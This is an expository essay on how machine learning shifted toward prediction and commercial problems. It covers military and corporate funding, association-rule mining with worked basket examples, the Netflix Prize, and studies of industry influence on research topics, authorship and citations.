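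In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman divided researchers who analyze data into "two cultures". Researchers in one culture start with a model of how the data arose. For bank loans, they might write an equation for how income and debt affect the chance of default, then estimate the size of each effect. Researchers in the other culture treat the process as unknown and use whatever program best predicts who will default. In *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, the historian Matthew Jones (2018) traces this preference for prediction to the 1950s, long before companies hired many machine learning researchers.

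### Military contracts

In the early 1960s, engineers at Philco, a division of the Ford Motor Company, worked on automatically recognizing features in photographs under an Army contract. Researchers at government laboratories, other companies, and universities such as Cornell and Stanford worked on similar problems, typically with a lot of military money. They called their subject pattern recognition. Many had trained in engineering or physics, and they kept some distance from both artificial intelligence and academic statistics.

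According to Jones, most of these researchers had stopped caring by the late 1960s whether their neural networks worked like a brain. They turned questions about perception into classification, which means assigning each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An Army program that has to sort photographs by whether they contain a tank can do so without any account of how people recognize tanks.

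Breiman's views also came partly from government work. As a consultant in the 1970s, he tried to predict air pollution in Los Angeles for the Environmental Protection Agency and to identify ships for what he called "spook agencies". The usual methods made him discard most of the measurements before he began. He preferred decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple tests, each depending on the result of the one before. A tree for identifying ships might start with length and then, only for long ships, check the position of the funnel. Breiman later developed random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees.

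Vladimir Vapnik reached a similar position without any involvement from American companies, while working at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought that modeling how data arose failed when each example had many measurements, so he looked directly for a function that separated the categories well.

### Bell Labs and IBM

Vapnik later moved to Bell Labs, where he worked with Isabelle Guyon and others on the support vector machine in the 1990s. The method treats each example as a point in space. A picture of a handwritten digit 20 pixels wide and 20 high becomes a point in 400 dimensions, with one number for the darkness of each pixel. To tell fours from nines, the program looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. A mathematical technique called a kernel also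 allows curved boundaries.

Bell Labs, a company laboratory, did much of the research on reading digits by machine. It had been working on the problem since the mid-1980s, mainly with neural networks. The US Postal Service supplied the training data because it wanted machines to read ZIP codes. In 1996 the equipment maker NCR put the laboratory's technology into machines that read checks, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Banks were among the technology's first customers.

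IBM's work on speech shows even more clearly how a company's resources could affect its researchers' methods. In the 1970s the company was looking for new uses for its mainframe computers. Most researchers in artificial intelligence thought a program needed knowledge of grammar and the world to understand language. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead estimated from large amounts of text how likely each word was to follow another. If a sound could be "two" or "too" and the previous word was "me", the program could choose "too" because "me too" is much more common than "me two".

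IBM's statistical approach to speech recognition required far more text than was easily available in electronic form. The company's best source was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 IBM's group had a system that could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Statistical methods were mainstream in language research by about 1992. At the University of Pennsylvania, Mitch Marcus led an effort to build a large collection of text for training programs, so universities could create some of the data they needed.

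### Shopping baskets

The clearest example of a company problem that became an academic subject is the search for association rules, statements such as "customers who buy bread and butter usually also buy milk". Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) introduced the problem in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, a paper from IBM's Almaden laboratory in California. Barcodes had recently enabled stores to record what each customer bought, rather than just total sales.

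The paper used two measures to select rules. Support is the share of all baskets that contain every item in the rule. Confidence is the share of baskets containing the items on the left side that also contain the item on the right:

support(X → Y) = baskets with both X and Y ÷ all baskets

confidence(X → Y) = baskets with both X and Y ÷ baskets with X

Suppose a store has these five baskets:

1. Bread, butter, milk
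2. Bread, butter, milk, eggs
3. Bread, butter
4. Milk, eggs
5. Bread, milk

Three of the five baskets contain bread and butter, and two of those also contain milk. The rule "bread and butter → milk" therefore has a support of 2/5, or 40 percent, and a confidence of 2/3, or 67 percent. The table compares it with some other rules.

| Rule | Baskets with left side | Baskets with both sides | Support | Confidence |
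|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and butter → milk | 3 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| Eggs → milk | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Butter → bread | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Bread → butter | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% |

The user chooses a minimum for each measure, and the program finds every rule that meets both. With minimums of 40 percent support and 60 percent confidence, all four rules pass. If the user raises the minimum support to 50 percent, the program leaves out "eggs → milk" even though that rule holds every time.

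A rule can have high confidence even when customers who buy one thing are no more likely than average to buy the other. Four of the five baskets, or 80 percent, contain milk, so people who bought bread and butter were less likely than average to buy milk. The rule still passes because so many customers buy milk.

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on 46,873 transactions from a large retailer. The data recorded which of 63 departments each customer had bought from but not which products, so the program could only find connections between departments. They set the minimum support at 1 percent and the minimum confidence at 50 percent, and the program found seven rules in under three minutes.

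The strongest rule was that 98.8 percent of customers who bought tires also paid for automotive services, compared with only about 16.5 percent of all customers, by the paper's figures. The connection was real, but a store manager could have found it without a computer. Another rule was probably more useful. About 67 percent of customers who bought home laundry appliances also bought a maintenance agreement. That works out to roughly 590 who bought the agreement and 290 who didn't, and the store could try to sell one to the second group.

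The retailer's purpose affected what counted as a good result. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to help managers arrange shelves, design coupons and decide what to put on sale. For example, finding the rules that led to Diet Coke might help a store sell more of it. They required a minimum level of support, the share of baskets containing a pattern, partly for statistical reasons and partly "for business reasons", since a rare pattern wasn't worth a manager's attention. At 1 percent, the program would discard any pattern found in fewer than 469 baskets. A medical researcher looking for a dangerous combination of drugs might care most about much rarer patterns.

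The paper contrasts this work with earlier programs that searched for scientific laws, such as Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. Those programs usually needed knowledge of the subject to choose among formulas that fitted the data. Business data were messier, with many causes operating at once, and the new program used no theory of why people shop as they do.

The baskets also interested computer scientists because there were far too many possible combinations of products to count. A store with 1,000 products has 2 to the power of 1,000. A year later, *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) introduced a method called Apriori, which relies on the fact that a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. In the five baskets above, bread and eggs appear together only once. If the minimum is two baskets, the program can ignore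 the combination of bread, eggs and milk without counting it. Apriori was about three times as fast as earlier methods on small problems and more than ten times as fast on large ones.

### Data mining as a business and a subject

By the early 1990s many companies had large databases that they used for billing and inventory but rarely analyzed. Usama Fayyad, a leading researcher, compared them to tombs that data entered and never left. The field of data mining brought together people from database research, machine learning and statistics who wanted to find useful information in these records.

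Jerome Friedman, a Stanford statistician who had worked with Breiman on decision trees, was skeptical about the boom. In *Data Mining and Statistics* (1997), he called data mining "largely a commercial enterprise" and compared it to a gold rush in which the people selling tools made the largest profits. A software package cost $50,000 to $100,000, and vendors warned customers that their competitors were already using one.

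The data mining packages contained decision trees, association rules and often neural networks, but almost none offered hypothesis tests, experimental design or ordinary linear regression. Scientists use hypothesis tests to check whether an apparent effect could be due to chance, and experiments to find out whether one thing causes another. Friedman thought the products emphasized attractive screens over the quality of the analysis. He also said that most academic research on data mining up to then had made small changes to existing methods or made them faster.

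Friedman also blamed statisticians, who had largely ignored neural networks, machine learning and databases, and who tended to reject a method until someone had proved mathematically that it worked. He quoted a 1997 review for a leading statistics journal in which an editor was "somewhat troubled" by a paper that relied on simulations. This gave computer scientists a large opportunity, because they were more willing to experiment.

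Around the end of the 1990s, Tom Mitchell's overview *Machine Learning and Data Mining* set out a research program based on practical uses. His main example was a program that had examined the records of 9,714 pregnant women, each described by 215 features, and found a group in which 60 percent needed an emergency Cesarean section, compared with 7 percent overall. Mitchell noted that he could have used bank loans instead. A patient's symptoms before delivery play the same part as a customer's balances before a default, so researchers could develop a method on one kind of record and use it on the other.

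It is hard to say which problems were specifically company problems. Analyzing shopping baskets clearly was one, but many methods developed for business were just as useful in hospitals and laboratories. In each setting, somebody already had a large collection of records and wanted to predict something from it.

### Search, advertising and films

Prediction became far more valuable to companies when search engines began to sell advertising. Suppose one advertiser offers $1 a click for an ad that 2 percent of viewers will click, and another offers 60 cents a click for an ad that 5 percent will click. If advertisers pay only for clicks, the first ad earns an average of 2 cents each time it appears and the second earns 3 cents. A company that misjudges the chance of a click and shows the first ad earns 1 cent less per search, or $1 million less over 100 million searches. It can avoid that loss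 by predicting clicks accurately, even if it doesn't know why people prefer the second ad.

The scholar Shoshana Zuboff argues that Google built its business on such predictions from about 2003. *2008*, a chapter in an online history of data science, cites her figure that revenue rose 3,590 percent in under four years. Google was also gaining users and advertisers, so better predictions can't have caused all of the increase, but they gave the company a strong reason to hire people who could reduce errors even slightly.

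In 2006 the film rental company Netflix got researchers to work on one of its problems without hiring them. It published about 100 million of its customers' film ratings, on a scale from one to five stars, and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict other ratings 10 percent more accurately than the company's own program.

Netflix measured accuracy by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If a customer gave three films 4, 2 and 5 stars and a program had predicted 3.5, 3 and 4, the errors would be 0.5, 1 and 1. The average of their squares is 0.75, and its square root is about 0.87 stars. A lower number is better, and squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

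The team that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 combined many different predictors. Jones considers this the most famous success of ensembles, which are collections of programs that produce a joint answer. Breiman had noted in 1996 that an ensemble could be very accurate but "almost inscrutable". In Jones's account, results like Netflix's led more researchers to accept methods that were accurate but hard to interpret, which later made it easier for neural networks to return.

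Netflix's contest was good for open research because university researchers could enter it and publish what they learned. But Netflix had chosen the data, the question and the measure of success. A program could score well without explaining why people liked the films they did, and the score didn't measure whether customers would discover films they would otherwise have missed.

In the same year, Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made the case for this way of working in an essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that subjects involving people, such as language, would probably never have theories as elegant as those of physics, and that researchers should accept this and use large amounts of data. They wrote that simple models with a lot of data consistently beat more elaborate models with less.

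Mitchell thinks the essay expressed what many people in the field had come to believe during the 2000s, that their algorithms were good enough and they needed more data and computing power. Jeff Hammerbacher, who built Facebook's data team, also quoted it approvingly. IBM's success with speech recognition was good evidence for the argument.

However, more data of the same kind doesn't correct a bias. In an example from Mitchell's overview, records show that women who give birth at home have fewer complications than women who give birth in a hospital, possibly because women with risky pregnancies choose hospitals. With ten times as many records, researchers could measure the difference more precisely, but they still couldn't conclude that it was safer to send a woman home.

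### The data universities could not get

Anyone with enough storage could copy web pages, as Google's founders had done as students at Stanford. Records of what people searched for, clicked on and bought afterward were much harder to obtain, and the privacy concerns over AOL's search data gave other companies a good reason not to share theirs.

The data shortage also affected research on shopping baskets, even though this had become a standard problem. Zimmermann found in *The Data Problem in Data Mining* that the main public collection for this work still contained only twelve data sets in 2014. In the related search for recurring sequences of events, non-disclosure agreements covered most of the real data that researchers had used, so nobody else could check their results.

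Many academics worked on companies' problems without the companies' data, and they often made up data instead. Agrawal and Srikant wrote a program that produced artificial transactions on the assumption that people tend to buy certain items together, such as sheets and pillowcases. Other researchers used the same kind of data to test faster methods. Zheng and colleagues compared the artificial transactions with real ones and found that they had different characteristics, and that the reported improvements did not carry over to the real data. According to Zimmermann, the improvements had been a product of how the artificial data were generated.

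Professors could not have answered some questions even with a copy of a company's data. A bank that wants to know which offer will keep a customer can send different offers to different people and compare the results, but a professor who has only the bank's old records can't. Search engines and online stores could run such experiments on enormous numbers of people, so the gap between what companies and universities could study probably grew in the 2000s.

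### Short-term research and better science

In 1999, the Computing Research Association reviewed the supply of computing researchers and judged that university research had become "much more short-term" and more like research in industry. It did not measure this change, and its judgment applied to computing as a whole. Friedman's complaint about incremental research on data mining supports the judgment for that area.

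The association thought this change in research encouraged people to leave universities, while critics of company hiring feared that departures would change the research. Both could happen at once, so finding many departures and many commercial topics in a field isn't enough to establish which came first.

Practical problems arguably improved machine learning. Breiman thought the most important advances in statistics had come from "involvement in challenging problems" in other fields rather than from introspection. Researchers had to invent better algorithms to handle databases that didn't fit in a computer's memory. Even Friedman, who thought little of data mining products, expected data mining to become a serious intellectual discipline, because most of the existing tools dated from a time when there was far less data.

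Commercial questions could also lead to deep ones. A bank might first ask which customers are likely to close their accounts, which a program can learn to predict from old records. But the bank really wants to know what would persuade them to stay. *Machine Learning and Data Mining* points out that this is a question about cause and effect, which is much harder to answer from records not collected in an experiment. Home births raise the same problem, so progress on the bank's question could also help doctors.

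The case is weaker for shopping baskets. Supermarkets might put bread and butter together so that customers remember to buy both, or far apart so that they walk past other products on the way. Which is better depends on whether people plan to buy the two together or do so on impulse. Twenty years after the first paper, researchers had developed many faster ways to find the patterns, but Zimmermann knew of no study that had compared the patterns with how people shopped.

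### Why the questions changed

The main explanations for the shift are the movement of researchers to companies, companies' control of data, and government funding. The record suggests that government-funded research did a lot to establish prediction as a goal, and that company data then drew researchers towards commercial subjects. The movement of researchers helped but was probably not the main cause.

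Some people, such as David Heckerman at Microsoft, changed research subjects when they joined a company. Company laboratories also brought together researchers who might otherwise never have met, such as Vapnik and Guyon, and the laboratories' publications influenced people elsewhere.

Company problems could spread much faster than people moved from universities to industry. A group at the University of Helsinki only needed to read about IBM's work on shopping baskets to take up the same problem. It published its own methods in *Improved Methods for Finding Association Rules* (Mannila, Toivonen and Verkamo, 1994) in February 1994, less than a year after IBM's paper. The IBM work also depended partly on people from universities. Tomasz Imielinski gave his address as Rutgers University, and Ramakrishnan Srikant was visiting from the University of Wisconsin. Visits and internships could therefore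 have done more than resignations to spread company problems, since visitors usually took the problems back to their universities.

The idea that people followed the data has more support. IBM had legal documents, retailers had sales records and search engines had users' clicks. Friedman attributed the sudden interest in data mining mainly to the involvement of database researchers, who worked where most of the data were. The timing also fits, since data mining took shape soon after companies began to store so much data.

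Computing power is a less convincing reason, at least for the 1990s. IBM's program analyzed the retailer's records in three minutes on a single workstation, and by about 1992 language researchers no longer needed mainframes. Governments, hospitals and observatories also had large collections of data. Having data doesn't determine what people do with it, either. Researchers could have used sales records to study why customers behave as they do, as the economists who joined Yahoo later did with other kinds of commercial data.

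Government funding can explain why so many researchers already judged programs by their predictions. The Army wanted to find tanks in photographs and the Postal Service wanted to read ZIP codes, and neither needed a theory of vision. Government money remained important after companies became interested. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and corporate members of Mitchell's center at Carnegie Mellon helped pay for his work on data mining.

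Many researchers may have learned from military contracts to judge a program by its errors, but the contracts don't explain why so many chose to work on data about shoppers' purchases. Governments also paid for the opposite approach. Federal money supported much of the artificial intelligence research that tried to write human knowledge into programs. After the Second World War, the success of applied statistics in the war effort won support for a more theoretical kind of statistics, which critics such as John Tukey of Princeton and Bell Labs thought had lost interest in real data. IBM's speech group developed its statistical approach for commercial reasons, even though the government had its own speech program.

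## What machine learning papers show about a change of agenda: text and citation studies

Historical documents show that machine learning researchers took up companies' problems in the 1990s and 2000s, but not what share of the field did so. Several research teams have tried to measure companies' influence by analyzing published papers. Most of those papers appeared after 2008, so the results are much more informative about the end of the 2000s than about the 1990s.

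### The most cited papers of 2008 and 2009

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) reports the measurement closest to the period. It covers 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), about half from 2008 and 2009 and the rest from 2018 and 2019. For each paper, it records the authors' employers, any funding they acknowledged, and whether they connected their work to a societal need.

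| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| A company author | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| A company author or company funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any mention of a societal need | 26% (12 of 47) | 30% (16 of 53) |
| At least some explanation of how the work meets it | 15% (7 of 47) | 9% (5 of 53) |

The last two rows come from adding up the scores that Birhane and colleagues published for each paper. By these scores, 28 papers mention a societal need, but the article's summary gives 32, so a few entries must be wrong.

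Companies already contributed to a lot of influential research by 2008. Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who found that 10 percent of papers at ICML and 10 percent at NeurIPS had a company author in 2005. By 2019 the share was 30 percent at ICML and 35 percent at NeurIPS. At a steady rate of increase, the share would have been about 15 percent in 2008, so companies probably had a larger share of the most cited papers than of all papers.

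Companies also funded many papers that none of their employees wrote. In 2008/09, 21 percent of the papers had company funding but no company author, almost as many as had a company author. Ten years later the funding-only share was 24 percent, so nearly all of the growth in company ties came from authorship. At the end of the 2000s, companies' grants and gifts to universities may have mattered about as much as their employees did.

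An author's employer is only a rough guide to whose problem a paper addresses. One of the most cited papers of 2008, by Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Andriy Mnih of the University of Toronto, tested a statistical method on Netflix's film ratings. John Langford, then at Yahoo, was an author of three of the 2009 papers. One described how to fit data with a huge number of features into limited memory, which is useful for filtering spam. Another was about running a learning program on several processors at once, which is useful to almost anyone with a lot of data. Classifying papers by employer would count the Netflix paper as academic and these two by Langford as corporate.

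A researcher's employer at the time of a paper also doesn't show where they worked before. Fernando Pereira and Andrew McCallum each had a paper in the early group while at a university, but both had previously worked for companies.

Birhane and colleagues also selected papers that later researchers found useful, because they used citation counts collected about a decade after the early papers appeared. At least 11 of the 47 are about deep neural networks or their components, which became dominant only later. A random sample from 2008 would probably have contained fewer of these papers and more on methods that people later abandoned, so it would better show what the field was working on at the time.

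### What the papers presented as valuable

Birhane and colleagues also read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the authors presented as desirable. For instance, if a paper stated that its method "outperforms" an older one, they recorded performance as a value. They began with a list of ethical principles and users' rights, then added other values as they found them.

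Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers. They agreed 87 percent of the time, but much of that could be chance, since most values are absent from most sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the values in each paper was 0.45. They agreed much more closely on which values were common overall, so the ranking of values is more reliable than the coding of any one paper.

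The most common value was performance, which appeared in 96 percent of the papers. Next came generalization, meaning that a method also works on new data or tasks (89 percent), building on past work (88 percent), quantitative evidence (85 percent), efficiency (84 percent) and novelty (77 percent). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and only two mentioned that the work could do harm.

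Birhane and colleagues argue that these values favor powerful organizations. Researchers usually show good performance by testing a program on a large existing data set, and companies can collect and process such data most easily. Papers that valued efficiency tended to do so because it allowed larger models or more data, and only 15 percent of them valued needing few resources.

This is plausible for 2018, when training the largest models was already expensive, but less convincing for 2008. A faster program also helps a university laboratory with old computers, and a shared test lets a doctoral student show that a method beats a company's. Government agencies wanted accurate predictions long before companies hired many machine learning researchers. Birhane and colleagues say only that companies' growing presence is consistent with the values they found, and they attribute the argument that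 companies caused those values to other scholars.

The percentages also don't show whether values changed between 2008 and 2018, because they combine the two groups. The annotations are public, so someone could calculate the percentages for each group. The scores for societal need can already be separated, and they changed little while the share of papers with company authors more than doubled. Chance could easily produce the difference between 26 and 30 percent in groups this small. Even if all four papers missing from the published scores belonged to the later group, there would be no clear increase.

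Most papers in both groups gave technical reasons for the work, such as making a method faster or understanding why it succeeded. This doesn't fit the idea that the field had simply started working for companies, but a technical paper can still be commercially useful. The coding scheme also has no category for a company's problem, so a paper about better advertising, which most people wouldn't call a societal need, could score the same as one about abstract mathematics.

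### Word patterns since 1987

One part of the study covers the 1990s. Birhane and colleagues trained simple programs on their annotated sentences to recognize values from the words used, then ran them on every NeurIPS paper since 1987. Claims about performance, accuracy and being "state-of-the-art" gradually became more common.

The programs recognized these three values fairly well in sentences they hadn't been trained on, because authors express them in a few standard words. The programs did poorly on most other values. Birhane and colleagues advise caution, since they trained the programs on papers from 2008 onwards and the field's vocabulary may have changed. A single matching sentence was enough for a paper to count, so the share could rise simply because papers got longer.

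Still, a gradual rise fits the historical record, in which researchers slowly moved from finding the right rule to making accurate predictions. The rise doesn't show what caused the change, because an Army laboratory, a bank and a university researcher who wants to beat a rival would all report accuracy.

### Measuring the range of topics

If companies influenced the research agenda, they might also have narrowed the range of subjects the field studied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in AI papers from a popular online archive where researchers post their work, often before publication. A program grouped the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, according to which words tended to appear together. Klinger and colleagues dropped 193 topics that were too general or too hard to interpret.

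Klinger and colleagues measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Rao–Stirling measure also accounts for how different the topics are, which the researchers judged by how often topics appear in the same papers. The Weitzman measure adds up the differences between the topics present and ignores how many papers each has.

Suppose two laboratories each publish ten papers, and each paper covers one topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, let the distance between image recognition and speech recognition be 0.2, and the distance from theorem proving to either one be 0.9.

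| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition papers | 8 | 4 |
| Speech recognition papers | 1 | 3 |
| Theorem proving papers | 1 | 3 |
| Balance | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Rao–Stirling | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Weitzman | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The first two measures use these formulas, where p is a topic's share of the papers and d is the distance between two topics:

balance = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Rao–Stirling = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

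Balance is the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics, if the first is put back before the second is picked. For laboratory A, this is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.34. Rao–Stirling is the average distance between two papers picked in the same way. The Weitzman score is the distance between the two closest topics, 0.2, plus the distance from them to the remaining topic, 0.9. Both laboratories score 1.1 because they work on the same three topics, even though laboratory A publishes little on two of them.

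Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with company authors were less diverse on every version of all three measures. Companies specialized in language, computer vision, recommendations, advertising and computing hardware. Universities did relatively more work on medicine, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning. They also specialized more in self-driving vehicles and computer security, so the division was not simply between commercial and noncommercial subjects.

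The evidence was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organizations and adjusted for how many papers each one published. Companies scored lower on two measures of diversity, balance and Rao–Stirling, in all six basic estimates, but only one of these estimates was clearly different from zero. The organizations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, though the margins of error for individual organizations were wide.

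### Fewer topics or a better method

Companies may have published on fewer topics because deep learning worked unusually well for images and language, and they had a lot of data of both kinds. University researchers had good reasons to use the same method even if no company had hired or paid any of them. That could also explain why leading universities published on a narrow range of topics.

The timing fits this explanation quite well. Topic diversity, as measured by balance and the Rao–Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread into different areas, and stopped rising around 2017. Companies' share of AI research almost doubled over about a decade, but the range of topics grew for the first half of that time, so company involvement can't have narrowed the field in any simple way.

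Klinger and colleagues reply that a successful method can still crowd out others too early. Neural networks are an example, because researchers had worked out many of the key ideas by the 1980s but lacked the computers and data to make full use of them until the 2010s. If everyone had abandoned the ideas in the meantime, the later progress might not have happened. But Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may be useless, for instance if academics keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones.

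Their results provide little evidence about the 2000s, since 94 percent of the AI papers in their sample appeared after 2012. In the mid-2000s, 15 companies contributed to almost 60 percent of the archive's few AI papers, but Ahmed and Wahed found a company author on only 10 percent of papers at the two main machine learning conferences. The archive's figure probably reflects who posted papers there more than who did AI research.

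### Citations

Companies could also influence the field by publishing papers that others build on. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. After they adjusted for topic, year and number of contributors, company papers still received roughly twice as many. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) also found that industry papers received more citations, but it assumed rather than measured that company ties mostly affect research agendas.

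A citation can mean that a researcher took up a company's problem, or only that the researcher used its software or compared a new method with its results. Companies may also hire people who already write highly cited papers, as the studies of career records suggest.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while recent ones mostly cited mathematics and computer science. A summary on co-author Rahwan's website, rahwan.me, adds that AI researchers came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. In a blog post on the results, Frank wrote that company laboratories were overtaking universities as the field's citation hubs.

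The decline in references to psychology fits the shift from imitating human thinking to making predictions, but that shift began before the hiring that department heads complained about. IBM's statistical approach to language also worked, so a university researcher might have stopped citing linguists because of the evidence rather than the company's influence.

To connect the change in citations with hiring, one would need to know whether researchers stopped citing psychology sooner in the areas from which companies hired most. A trend for AI as a whole can't show this, because company hiring grew, computers improved and statistical methods became more successful over the same decades.

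### Industry's share of people and models

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, combined measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research. According to MIT Sloan, they were worried about public-interest research that may not be profitable. They found that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, and that the number of faculty hired by AI companies had grown eightfold since 2006, according to Today in the Markets.

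The increase in the share of AI doctorates going to industry is probably real but somewhat exaggerated by the starting year, 2004, when company hiring had only begun to recover from the dot-com crash. In the Taulbee Survey for 2000/01, 38 percent of AI graduates with known jobs went to industry. Measured from that year, the share would have less than doubled by 2020, instead of more than tripling.

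The eightfold growth in faculty hires is close to the increase in Gofman and Jin's records. The two figures may come from the same data, so neither should be treated as independent confirmation of the other. Few AI professors had left universities by 2008/09, but companies already had ties to many of the most cited papers.

Industry's lead in large models is even greater. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), citing an article by Ahmed and colleagues, reports that companies had built all ten of the largest models. Ahmed said that many academics had abandoned lines of research because they couldn't match companies' computers and engineers. This is fairly direct testimony that companies can change what academics work on without hiring them. But it concerns a time when the best models were extremely expensive, and computing power mattered less in the 1990s.

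Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes a decades-long division of labor between universities and companies that a few companies began to erase. That division can't have been very strict in machine learning, given how much basic research came from Bell Labs and IBM.

The growth in company authorship is also weak evidence that companies took professors away from universities. Jurowetzki and colleagues divided the credit for each paper at the 2019 NeurIPS conference among its authors, and found that Google had the equivalent of 167 papers and Stanford, the next largest contributor, had 82. Google's authors could have been former professors, new doctoral graduates, interns, professors with joint appointments, or people who had spent their whole careers in company laboratories. Companies had long hired far more new doctoral graduates than professors,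 so even if company authors changed the research agenda, most of them may never have been professors.

### Papers written together

Houssard used 9,253 papers with published computer code to test whether academics had adopted companies' ways of working. About 80 percent had only academic authors, 5 percent had only company authors and the rest had both. Houssard measured the range of topics with Shannon entropy, which is low when most papers are on a few topics and high when they are spread evenly over many. He repeatedly drew samples of equal size, since a larger group of papers tends to cover more topics.

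Academic papers covered more topics than company papers in every area he examined. Papers by mixed teams resembled company papers in their topics and were less likely to combine topics in unusual ways. In this sample, 23 percent of academic papers went on to full publication, compared with 14 percent of mixed papers and 5 percent of company papers.

Houssard concludes that a company author pulls a team towards the company's interests. That may be true, but academics who already work on advertising or image recognition are also more likely to find a co-author at a company. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same academics' papers before, during and after they worked with a company.

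Mixed teams may have been important in the 1990s, because university and company researchers could work together without anyone resigning, as they did on IBM's first paper on shopping baskets. Klinger and colleagues found that 60 percent of company papers in their sample also had a university author, but no similar figure seems to exist for the 1990s. The purely academic teams in Houssard's study kept a wider range of topics and different habits even after years of heavy company involvement. This is evidence that companies' interests had not taken over the whole field.

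### The missing study of the 1990s

No published study appears to have classified machine learning papers from the 1990s by both subject and author's employer. The papers still exist, so researchers could do this without much new technology.

Researchers could draw a random sample of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the main data mining conference for each year from about 1988 to 2008. For each paper, they would record the source of the data, the problem the authors said motivated the work, and how they measured success. Annotators should not see the authors' names or employers, so that they don't find commercial motives only where they expect them. Recording the funding would also help, because so many papers from 2008/09 had company money but no company author.

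If the share of papers using company data had doubled from 10 to 20 percent, a sample of about 200 papers from before the change and 200 from after it would usually be enough to detect the increase. Comparing individual specialties would require a larger sample.

To test whether departures to industry caused a turn to commercial topics, researchers would have to compare the former students and co-authors of people who moved to companies with similar researchers whose colleagues stayed. Counting papers on those topics would not be enough. If the first group turned to commercial problems more often after the departures, hiring would be a likely cause. If both groups changed at the same time, perhaps soon after a company released a large data set, the data would be a better explanation. If the people who left had already worked on commercial problems for years, companies may mostly have hired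 researchers whose interests suited them.
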